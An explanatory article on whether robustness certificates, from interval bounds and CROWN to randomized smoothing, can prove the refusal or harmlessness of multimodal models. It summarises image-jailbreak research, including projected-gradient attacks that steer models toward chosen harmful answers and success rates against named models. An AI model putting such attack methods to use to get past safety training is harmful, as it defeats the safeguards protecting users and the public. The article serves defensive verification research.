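# Can certified robustness guarantees cover the safety behaviour of multimodal models?

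## What does a robustness certificate promise, and what would a safety certificate have to promise?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model gives the same decision for every input within a stated distance of a given one. The idea developed around image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can usually make such a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A certificate rules out every adversarial example within the stated distance, including those nobody has thought of yet.

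Like image classifiers, multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in free text, can be fooled by doctored images, but the consequences are worse than a wrong label. A doctored image can make such a model carry out a request it would otherwise refuse, such as one for help with a violent crime. An input built to do this is called a jailbreak. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and test them with attacks, but new jailbreaks keep appearing. A proof would rule out jailbreaks among the inputs it covered. But "safe" has at least four meanings, so it is less obvious what to prove than it is for a classifier, where the label only has to stay the same.

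### Measuring a small change

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, each on a scale from 0 to 255 (or from 0 to 1 after rescaling). An adversarial perturbation is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. Three distances are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. L2 distance is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, so under a limit of 16/255 the attacker can change every value in the picture by up to 16 steps out of 255. L0 distance is the number of positions that changed, regardless of how much. It suits text, where swapping one word for another has no obvious size. The perturbation set contains all inputs within the chosen limit.

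How much a certificate covers depends on the distance it uses. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that a perturbation of L2 length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers, the same length comes to less than one step per number. An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 can build perturbations with an L2 length of about 24, so a proof for L2 distance 1.0 doesn't cover most of what that attacker can do. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of the field, prove the general version of this mismatch and warn that an attacker can get around a guarantee by working in a different norm. For example, rotating a picture slightly changes many pixel values but hardly changes what a person sees. Some jailbreaks don't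 rely on small changes at all, such as the picture puzzles and visual ciphers that Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used against six frontier models in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*.

### Failing to find an attack

Most evidence about robustness comes from attacking a model and counting how often the attacks succeed. A low count may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. As Cohen and colleagues note, one learns only that "a specific attack was unable to find any" adversarial example. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked good on this kind of evidence.

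Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found a way to tell the two explanations apart. They searched by brute force for short strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce a particular, very unlikely next token. This gave them a set of problems with known solutions. They then tried two leading text attacks of the time on the same problems. The better attack solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens; the other never reached 10%. Both attacks had mostly failed against a chat model with safety training, but since they also missed most of the solutions known to exist, that failure was not evidence that the model was safe.

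Image attacks have since gone through a similar cycle. For some years, an image tuned to jailbreak one model usually failed on others, so keeping a model's weights private seemed to offer some protection. Then Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled the image during the search, and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of the exact words. One image, built on a single open model, raised the average rate of harmful answers on three small commercial models from 20% to 32%. That rise is modest, but the two older optimised attacks in the same comparison produced harmful answers less often than no attack at all, so a tester who relied on them would have concluded that images posed no danger to these models.

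The same caution applies to models that do well. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a broad safety benchmark, jailbreaks raised the average success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 4% to 33%, while the Claude models stayed near zero. These results help in choosing between models, but the low rates show only that particular attacks failed. According to *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, attacks overestimate a model's robustness because they miss weaknesses, while proofs underestimate it because they are cautious.

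### The certificate itself

Write f for the model, x for the input, D for the distance and r for a radius. A certificate at x is a proof of this statement:

for all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).

The certified radius is the largest r for which the proof holds. The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker searches, so it holds against attackers who know every weight in the model and against future attack methods.

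Proof procedures can be complete or incomplete, and deterministic or probabilistic. If a complete procedure fails to certify an input, an adversarial example exists. An incomplete procedure may fail only because its bounds are loose, so its failure does not show whether the input is fragile. Deterministic procedures never certify a fragile input, while probabilistic ones may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Any of these procedures can also yield a vacuous certificate, a bound that is valid but too weak to exclude anything, such as "the chance of a harmful answer is at most 100%."

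The right-hand side of the statement is f(x), the model's own decision, and the correct answer doesn't appear in the statement at all. Cullen and colleagues base much of their critique on this. They argue that a certificate measures the distance to the "nearest class changing example", not whether the current class is right. Their example is a useless classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence, and so receives a certificate everywhere. Even an adversarial example can be certified if it lies far enough inside the wrong region.

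Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose labels are certified not to change within a given radius. Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at L2 radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. The corresponding classifiers were right on 67% and 44% of unaltered pictures. Calculating certified accuracy requires true labels, which exist for a test set but not for new images that users upload.

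### How an image reaches the words

Most open multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder, often one that its makers trained beforehand to match pictures with captions, turns the pixels into vectors. A projector, which may be as simple as one matrix, converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then reads the converted image alongside the user's text and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and adds it to what it has already read. For an image x, a prompt t and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

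p(y | x, t) = p(y₁ | x, t) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, t) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, t) · …

Every factor depends smoothly on x. An attacker with access to the weights can therefore calculate, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes a chosen harmful answer more likely. They nudge every value in the direction that makes the answer more likely, clip the result back into the perturbation set and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, and it works almost unchanged on multimodal models. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) add that the encoders often keep the weaknesses they had as stand-alone vision models.

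Attackers have no such slope to follow in text, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. They also have fewer possible inputs to choose from. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared the two for MiniGPT-4, an early open model in which a picture takes up the space of 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 possible pictures, against 10^128 strings of 32 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand. Their text attack used about twelve times as much computation as their image attack and still did worse at the task it was optimising. They noted that better text methods might narrow the gap.

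The papers by Qi and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues are the starting point for image jailbreaks, though the models they attacked are long out of date. Qi and colleagues optimised one image to make 66 hateful sentences more likely, then paired it with requests not used in the optimisation. With an L-infinity limit of 16/255, the share of violence and crime requests that MiniGPT-4 carried out rose from 50% to 80%. The initial 50% shows how weak its safety training was. Carlini and colleagues forced toxic output from three model families in every trial, with average L2 changes between 0.86 and 3.91. Their experiments also showed that once a model begins its answer with something harmful, it tends to continue on its own, so the attacker only has to control the opening.

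After three years of safety training, multimodal models are still vulnerable to adversarial images. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran bounded L-infinity attacks on three recent open models in September and October 2026. The models gave harmful answers to about 5% of the requests when asked in plain text. With an optimised image, the averages rose to 84% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 86% for InternVL3.5-8B and 98% for Gemma-3-12B. Images optimised on Qwen3-VL also succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two closed models that the attackers could only query.

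In a side experiment relevant to certification, they took two separate jailbreak images for Qwen3-VL and looked for a curved path between them that stayed inside the perturbation set. All 21 images they sampled along the path worked as jailbreaks, compared with 12 of 21 on a straight line between the same two images. The successful attacks on that model seem to form connected regions, so a defender probably couldn't remove them by patching individual images.

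### Four things "safe" could mean

Qi and colleagues doubted that certificates would help here, partly because of the computation they require and partly because most certified defences rely on a fixed list of classes. A model that generates free-form text has no such list, so a safety certificate would have to specify which decision must stay the same. There are several candidates.

**The filter keeps flagging the input.** Many systems put a safety filter, a separate classifier, in front of the main model. If the filter s labels an image x and prompt t unsafe, the certificate would state that s(x′, t) = unsafe for every image x′ in the perturbation set. This is an ordinary label certificate, so the existing mathematics applies unchanged. The only new element is that the two kinds of error are not equally serious, since changing "safe" to "unsafe" only annoys a user. However, the proof covers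 only the filter. If the filter wrongly labels a harmful request safe, that label can also be certified, and the certificate gives no guarantee about how the main model will respond.

**The model keeps refusing.** Here the decision is in the model's answer, which is a string of text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that treating every possible string as its own class makes the certificate useless. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I can't help with that" would count as different decisions. A refusal certificate therefore needs a function R that sorts answers into refusals and everything else. It states that R(f(x′, t)) = refusal for every altered image x′ it covers, where f(x′, t) is the model's answer to that image and a fixed prompt t. Seferis and colleagues treat this as the crucial case in content moderation, where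 a system that has refused a harmful query should go on refusing whatever the attacker does to the image.

**The answer is harmless.** Here the extra function H classifies the text as harmful or harmless, and the certificate guarantees that H(f(x′, t)) = harmless for every x′ in the set. An answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless, because it may be vague, wrong or off the subject. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that, in tests on successive versions of Google's Gemma models, counting every non-refusal as a successful attack overstated the number of harmful answers by a factor of two to three, and by a factor of six to sixteen for attacks carried over from one version to another.

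A refusal certificate is thus the stricter of the two when the request is harmful, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to danger. It is useless for an innocent request. If someone asks for a summary of a web page and an image on that page carries an attack, the request itself gives the model no reason to refuse, so only harmlessness is worth proving. But harm is a matter of judgement, so in practice H has to be a judge, usually another language model, and the certificate is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts. Carlini and colleagues used a simple list of toxic words, which flagged an answer in which the model swore at the user and then said it was kidding.

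**A harmful answer stays improbable.** Language models normally pick their tokens at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same input can produce a refusal one minute and a recipe the next. With random sampling, f(x, t) is not a single answer, and the three statements above need rewording. The natural form is a bound on a probability:

for all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ r, Pr[H(answer) = harmful | x′, t] ≤ ε.

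The bound ε cannot be zero for a model that samples from its full vocabulary, because every token, and therefore every harmful text, has some positive probability. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to safety training. They treat a trained system as a mixture of a harmful mode, with weight λ, and a safe mode, with weight 1 − λ. In their model, training shrinks λ but leaves it above zero, and an attacker's examples in the prompt shift the balance back towards harm. The two modes are an assumption, but it has some support. When they fitted mixtures to the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, two components described the data better than one, three or four.

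This last property is much stronger than what a label certificate guarantees. A proof about the most likely label would hold if 60% of the answers were harmless at every point of the perturbation set. An attacker who submits the same image ten times would then have up to a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Even with ε at one in a thousand, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts could have about a 63% chance of success. How small ε has to be depends on how often an attacker can try and how bad one success would be, and neither figure comes from the mathematics of certification.

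### One input at a time

A robustness certificate usually covers only inputs near a particular x. For a multimodal model, if only the image varies, the certificate also applies to only one prompt t, and a different prompt needs a new proof. Cullen and colleagues call this local robustness and contrast it with global robustness, in which any two inputs within a distance ε of each other receive the same label unless the model abstains on one of them. Global guarantees exist for certain specially built classifiers, often with smaller radii.

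Suppose a developer certifies refusal for 90 out of 100 harmful requests in a test set. Each certificate is a theorem about one request, and the 90% rate is an average over the test set. That average supports a statistical estimate for new requests as long as they come from the same source as the old ones, but attackers have good reason to choose requests that don't. Rewording any of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, gives a prompt that a certificate for the original would not cover. The average also depends on the mix of topics in the test set, because results vary a great deal between topics. In the *Jailbreak Connectivity* experiments, Zhang and colleagues' attacks on InternVL3.5-8B succeeded with 10% of malware requests and with all of the requests in six other categories.

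A developer could instead compute a new certificate for each input as it arrives, but the image that arrives may already have been tampered with. Whether the certificate still helps depends on who made the image, and Carlini and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, an honest user passes on an image that a third party has tampered with. If the original image lies within the certified radius of the tampered one, the tampering did not change the model's decision. In the second, the user is the attacker, has no need to hide anything, and can start from random noise. There is then no original image to measure the distance from. The certificate applies to images near the one the attacker sent, so if the model complies with a harmful request given that image, a valid certificate can confirm that it would also have complied given any nearby image.

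## Why can't the bounds be computed through the whole network?

The perturbation set contains far too many images for a developer to prove a property by checking them one by one. Formal verification instead treats the images as one set, works out layer by layer which values the network could produce from that set, and checks that every possible output leads to the same decision. It gives deterministic proofs for small networks, but so far it fails on networks the size of a multimodal chatbot.

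### Boxes

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper bound on every number in the network. These bounds form a box with centre μ and radius r. For an image whose perturbation is limited to ε in the L-infinity norm, the first box is centred on the image and has radius ε in every direction.

Most simple networks alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule for a box:

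new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. The formula uses |W| because in the worst case every input moves in whichever direction pushes the output furthest. The second operation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls as its input rises, so a box with limits l and u becomes a box with limits ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

At the end, each class's score has a lower and an upper limit. The certificate holds if the lower limit for the right class is above the upper limit for every other class. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

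It is cheap because a box ignores how the numbers inside it are related. Let x lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

At least one of h₁ and h₂ is always zero, so y is the absolute value of x and lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation bounds h₁ and h₂ separately between 0 and 1, then adds the limits to get a range of 0 to 2 for y. It therefore can't prove that y is below 1.5, even though this is true, because separate intervals don't capture the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never large together.

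Such errors compound, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the boxes can widen exponentially with depth. To split a verification job between two graphics processors, they had to replace some tighter bounds with intervals. This moved the final bounds by about 4 to 6 units in a four-layer digit classifier and by more than 700 in a six-layer one.

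### Lines

A linear relaxation keeps some of the information that a box loses. Instead of two numbers, it stores two linear functions of the original input, one that always lies below the true value and one that always lies above it. Linear layers fit this format exactly. ReLU does not, so CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, encloses it between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative l and a positive u, then

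λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ is any slope between 0 and 1.

In the example, both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which the intervals could not prove. The lower bound on y depends on the slope chosen for each ReLU's lower bound. A slope of 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂ gives y ≥ x, which still allows y = −1, while equal slopes give the exact bound, y ≥ 0. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore tunes each neuron's slope separately.

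Linear bounds are still loose. In the example, the upper bound is 1 everywhere, even at x = 0, where y is 0. This looseness carries into later layers, which add their own. Linear relaxations are therefore incomplete, just like interval bounds.

### Cases

A verifier can remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ is zero and plain intervals give the right range for y. They also give the right range if x is between −1 and 0. This strategy, called branch and bound, splits on neurons that could be either on or off, computes new bounds for each case, and stops when it has proved all the cases or found a counterexample. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with tuned linear bounds and handles thousands of cases at once. Other exact solvers represent each neuron's on/off state as a variable that must be 0 or 1, and pass the problem to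 general optimisation software.

Exact methods can find adversarial images that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of projected gradient descent from each of ten random starts. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same perturbation limit that the network classified as a two.

Exact verification can take a lot of computing time because n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is more than 10^18 for 60 neurons. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is both exact and fast on every network.

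Computing the bounds also takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, and the slopes needed about 1.5 gigabytes when the tool worked on some four thousand cases at a time. A vision transformer with only 75,000 parameters needed about one gigabyte. Developers of large models routinely spread the weights over many processors, but that saved nothing here because the weights took up so little of the memory.

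### Training a network to be provable

Another option is to change the network instead of the proof. In certified training, the developer computes bounds during training and penalises the network when they are bad. Gowal and colleagues use the loss

L = κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

In the worst-case scores, the correct class takes its lower limit and every other class takes its upper limit. Training starts with κ = 1 and no perturbation, then gradually shifts weight to the worst-case term and enlarges the box. Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained this way become easy to bound, so crude intervals gave better certified results than more refined bounds that need more computation.

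But these networks are less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which get more than 95% of pictures right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six provable networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained. At an L-infinity radius of 2/255, the better-certified of two CIFAR-10 networks classified 84% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66%. At 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Qi and colleagues allowed their jailbreak images twice that radius, 16/255.

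The numbers fall further on harder image sets. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, the best of these networks was right on 42% of pictures and had a certified accuracy of 28%, at a radius of only 1/255. The available figure for ImageNet's thousand categories dates from 2018, when Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 6% at 1/255 on pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Random guessing would get 0.1%, so the bound wasn't vacuous, but the classifier wasn't good enough to deploy.

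Even networks trained this way can be hard to verify. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per picture, and 5% of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time. For a wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the proofs covered 60% of pictures and another 14% were undecided. That network may well be more robust than the narrower one, where the proofs covered 66%, but the verifier couldn't prove it.

Interval analysis also has proven limits that hold however the network is trained. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered three points on a line, each with a label and a surrounding interval, where neighbouring intervals touch. They proved that no ReLU network of any size or shape lets interval analysis certify the right label on every smaller interval inside these regions. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved a stronger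 result that holds even when there are gaps between the regions. If the points are two units apart with alternating labels, and each needs a certified radius α of at most 1, interval analysis cannot certify any such network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points or more. With α = 0.5, certification is already impossible on nine points. Networks with one hidden layer that are robust on these points always exist, so the limit comes from interval analysis.

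Mirman and colleagues think these results help to explain why provable networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. This is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it. The three-point theorem assumes that robustness is proved right up to the point where the regions meet, and real photographs of different things are usually too far apart for their regions to meet. The theorems also don't apply to linear relaxations or branch and bound, which require more computation.

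### What transformers add

In the networks so far, the weights stay fixed while the input varies. A transformer, the design behind language models and most modern image encoders, computes some of its weighting from the input itself. The step that does this is attention, which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) writes as

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

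Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token, each computed from the layer's input, and d is a fixed number. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each token is to every other. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses them to average the rows of V. When the image changes, Q, K and V can all change at once.

Linear bounds become loose when two unknowns are multiplied. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. At q = k = 0 their product is 0. But a linear lower bound can't be higher than −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it can't be higher than −1 at (0, 0), which is halfway between them. By the same argument, the upper bound there is at least 1. The best linear bounds at the centre therefore allow the full range from −1 to 1. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) shows how to carry linear bounds through the products in attention,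 first through the scores and then through the weighted average of V, but each product adds slack of this kind.

Softmax has a similar problem to the one with h₁ and h₂. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each can receive a weight between 0.12 and 0.88. Intervals allow both weights to be 0.88 at the same time, although they must add up to one. Verifiers can add that constraint back, as the tool described in *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) does. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived tighter bounds on softmax, which certified more inputs than the earlier linear bounds on small models for handwritten digits and sentence sentiment.

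Layer normalisation also widens the bounds, because it divides each token's vector by its standard deviation, which is itself uncertain. If a number lies between −1 and 1 and the divisor between 0.1 and 2, the result can be anywhere from −10 to 10. Splitting into cases also helps less than it does with ReLU, which becomes exactly linear after one split. Softmax and the smooth activation functions common in transformers stay curved however finely a verifier splits them.

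A large model repeats all this dozens of times. Verifiers already have difficulty with the first layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ran 480 checks on attention in that layer of the 124-million-parameter version. With a perturbation of 0.005, intervals certified 8.5% of them and CROWN certified 0.2%. A method designed around the products in attention certified most of them, and it could be extended to the second layer. But these certificates cover only attention inside the model, not the token that GPT-2 finally produces.

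Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model" and that bounds carried through attention often become too loose to be useful. They propose verifying one block of layers at a time, with an assumed box of inputs for each block. If the outputs of every block provably fit inside the box assumed for the next one, the separate proofs combine into a proof for the whole model. The outputs don't fit yet. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the box that Ladner and Althoff could handle was about five times too small.

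Better bounds would also help only where the property is true. In the same experiments, GPT-2 changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when one word in the text was replaced with a synonym.

Long inputs can have the same effect as depth. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studied recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running state forward. In two common types, the GRU and the LSTM, the radius that intervals could certify collapsed as the altered token moved further back, and at 128 tokens back it was typically no more than a thousandth of the radius for the adjacent token. It did not collapse in two newer designs with a simpler update rule, one of them Mamba. The choice of architecture therefore matters a good deal, but developers of large multimodal models have rarely chosen one with verification in mind.

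### The largest networks so far

The annual VNN-COMP contest best shows what verifiers can do. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each tool must prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven in July 2026. α,β-CROWN, which had won every year from 2021 to 2024, came first in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers had built in two months with an AI coding agent, finished close behind.

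The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers that can vary | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 of 1,080 | 662 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 0 |
| Convolutional network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 of 200 | 38 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 0 |

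A high parameter count doesn't rule out a proof, as VGG16 shows. VGG16 is an older image classifier without attention, and some of its 18 verification problems let only a single pixel change. The difficulty of a proof depends more on how many neurons could be either on or off under the perturbation than on the number of weights.

The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG16 and were simplified to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers, use batch normalisation (which divides by a fixed number after training) instead of layer normalisation, and classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. The perturbation limit is 1/255. The benchmark's organisers removed pictures that were easy to attack or easy to prove, so the score of 123 out of 200 is for hard cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Under the contest rules, a claimed proof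 counts unless someone produces a counterexample, and this benchmark has hardly any counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, so its perfect score here is weak evidence. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

Two other benchmarks include transformers among networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only four or five input numbers vary. The contest also had one benchmark labelled multimodal, with 50 problems on a single network. The two leading tools found counterexamples to all 50.

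The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to testing a safety property. It has two sentence classifiers for chatbots, one that recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one that handles medical queries. Its creators suggest using such verified models as filters in front of larger systems. They generated altered versions of each sentence, converted them into vectors with a language model, and drew the smallest box around the vectors. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in that box. A proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the vectors, so a new rewording can land outside the box and lose the guarantee. Even within the boxes, 61% of the properties were false, although the creators had trained the classifiers to resist attacks there.

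### From scores to a written answer

Even if someone obtained good bounds on a large language model's scores for the next token, they would not complete the proof as they would for an image classifier. The bounds would cover only one token, and every later token depends on the ones before it.

If the bounds overlap so that either of two tokens could score highest, a verifier has to follow both. The image is still uncertain at the next step, so the verifier must repeat the whole calculation for each branch. With two possible tokens at each step, there are about a thousand branches after ten tokens and about 10^30 after a hundred.

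When a model samples tokens at random, we have to bound the probability of each token rather than just determine which is most likely, and these bounds multiply over the response. If each token of a twenty-token refusal has a probability between 0.8 and 1, the probability of the full refusal is between about 1% and 100%, a bound that is valid but almost useless.

The branching is more manageable when the input is fixed. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Each extension takes one run of the model, and a separate test decides whether each answer is acceptable. At every stage the verifier has a lower and an upper bound on the total probability of acceptable answers, and the gap between them is the probability of the branches it has not resolved. These bounds are guaranteed, but only for one exact prompt.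 To cover a set of altered images, the verifier would need bounds on every token probability at every branch, and computing those involves all the same difficulties with attention and depth.

It is also hard to define a safe answer in a form that verifiers can check. Most verifiers check linear properties of the scores, such as "the score for cat minus the score for dog is positive." A fixed refusal can be put in this form if the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The verifier would show that "Sorry" scores higher than every other first token, then that the refusal's second token scores higher than its alternatives, and so on. But this requires the same wording for every altered image, a definition that Seferis and colleagues rejected as too strict. Checking only the first token isn't enough, because an answer that begins with "Sorry" can still end with harmful instructions.

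Harmlessness has no such linear form. It depends on the meaning of the finished text, so the verifier would have to carry its bounds through the model and the discrete choice of a token at every step, and then through the judge. The contest's new specification language, released in 2026, can describe properties that involve several networks, which makes this problem easier to write down but doesn't make it easier to solve.

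No method of this kind has certified refusal, harmlessness or any other safety property of a large multimodal model. The vision transformers in the contest have at most 76,000 parameters. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the smaller models that Zhang and colleagues jailbroke with images in 2026, has about 8 billion, roughly 100,000 times as many. Randomized smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer calculation because it uses only the model's outputs.

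## How does randomized smoothing certify a model without looking inside it?

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed model that labels pictures by taking a vote among an existing classifier's answers, and it proves a guarantee for that vote. To label a picture, the smoothed model makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs the existing classifier, called the base model, on every copy and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, the new set of noisy copies looks almost the same as the old one, so the vote can't shift far. The proof gives a numerical limit on that shift. It needs only the votes, so it works as readily for a model with billions of parameters as for a small one.

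### Noise and a vote

The noise is Gaussian. For every number in the picture, the smoothed model draws a random value from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it. If f is the base model, the smoothed model g is

g(x) = the class c for which Pr[f(x + noise) = c] is largest.

The developer picks σ in advance and uses the same value for every input. The noise is much larger than the attacks it guards against. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 194 on a 224 by 224 colour picture, roughly a hundred times the largest radius the method can certify in practice at that noise level.

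Let A be the winning class and p_A the clean probability, which is the chance that the base model returns A on a noisy copy of the unattacked picture. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p_A is above one half, g returns A for every picture within L2 distance R of x, where

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) = 3.09. An evenly split vote therefore gets a radius of zero, and the radius grows as more of the votes agree and as the noise increases. Two earlier proofs, one based on the theory of data privacy, gave smaller radii for the same votes.

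If the developer also has an upper bound p_B on the runner-up class's share of the votes, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is larger when the losing votes are spread over many classes. Cohen and colleagues found that most losing votes usually go to a single runner-up, so they set p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the radius formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

### The worst possible base model

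The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Before the attack, the noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, and the base model answers A on a share p_A of it. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which moves the centre to x + δ. The worst case is the smallest share of the moved cloud on which the base model could still answer A, given only p_A.

An adversary designing the base model would have to make it answer A on pictures that make up a share p_A of the original cloud, but would want those pictures to make up as little of the moved cloud as possible. The best plan is to add pictures in order, starting with those rarest in the moved cloud relative to the original, until their share of the original cloud reaches p_A. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from.

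For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio that sets the order is

(density at z in the moved cloud) / (density at z in the original cloud) = exp(δᵀz/σ² + b),

where b does not depend on z. The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst base model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and answers A on the side away from the attack.

This reduces the problem to one dimension. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, the L2 length of δ, and leaves a gap of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖. Dividing by σ and applying Φ gives the share of votes that A keeps in the worst case:

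p_adv = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A still wins while p_adv is above one half, which means while ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

R is the largest radius anyone can prove from p_A alone, because the model with the flat boundary has the same p_A and fails just beyond R. A particular model may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed model that gives the same answer everywhere but for which the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

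For safety, p_adv is often more useful than the radius, since a bare majority of harmless votes may not be enough. If the smoothed model returns a decision only when its probability exceeds a decision threshold τ, the radius becomes

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9993, a threshold of one half gives a radius of 1.60. A threshold of 0.99 gives 0.44.

### Counting the votes

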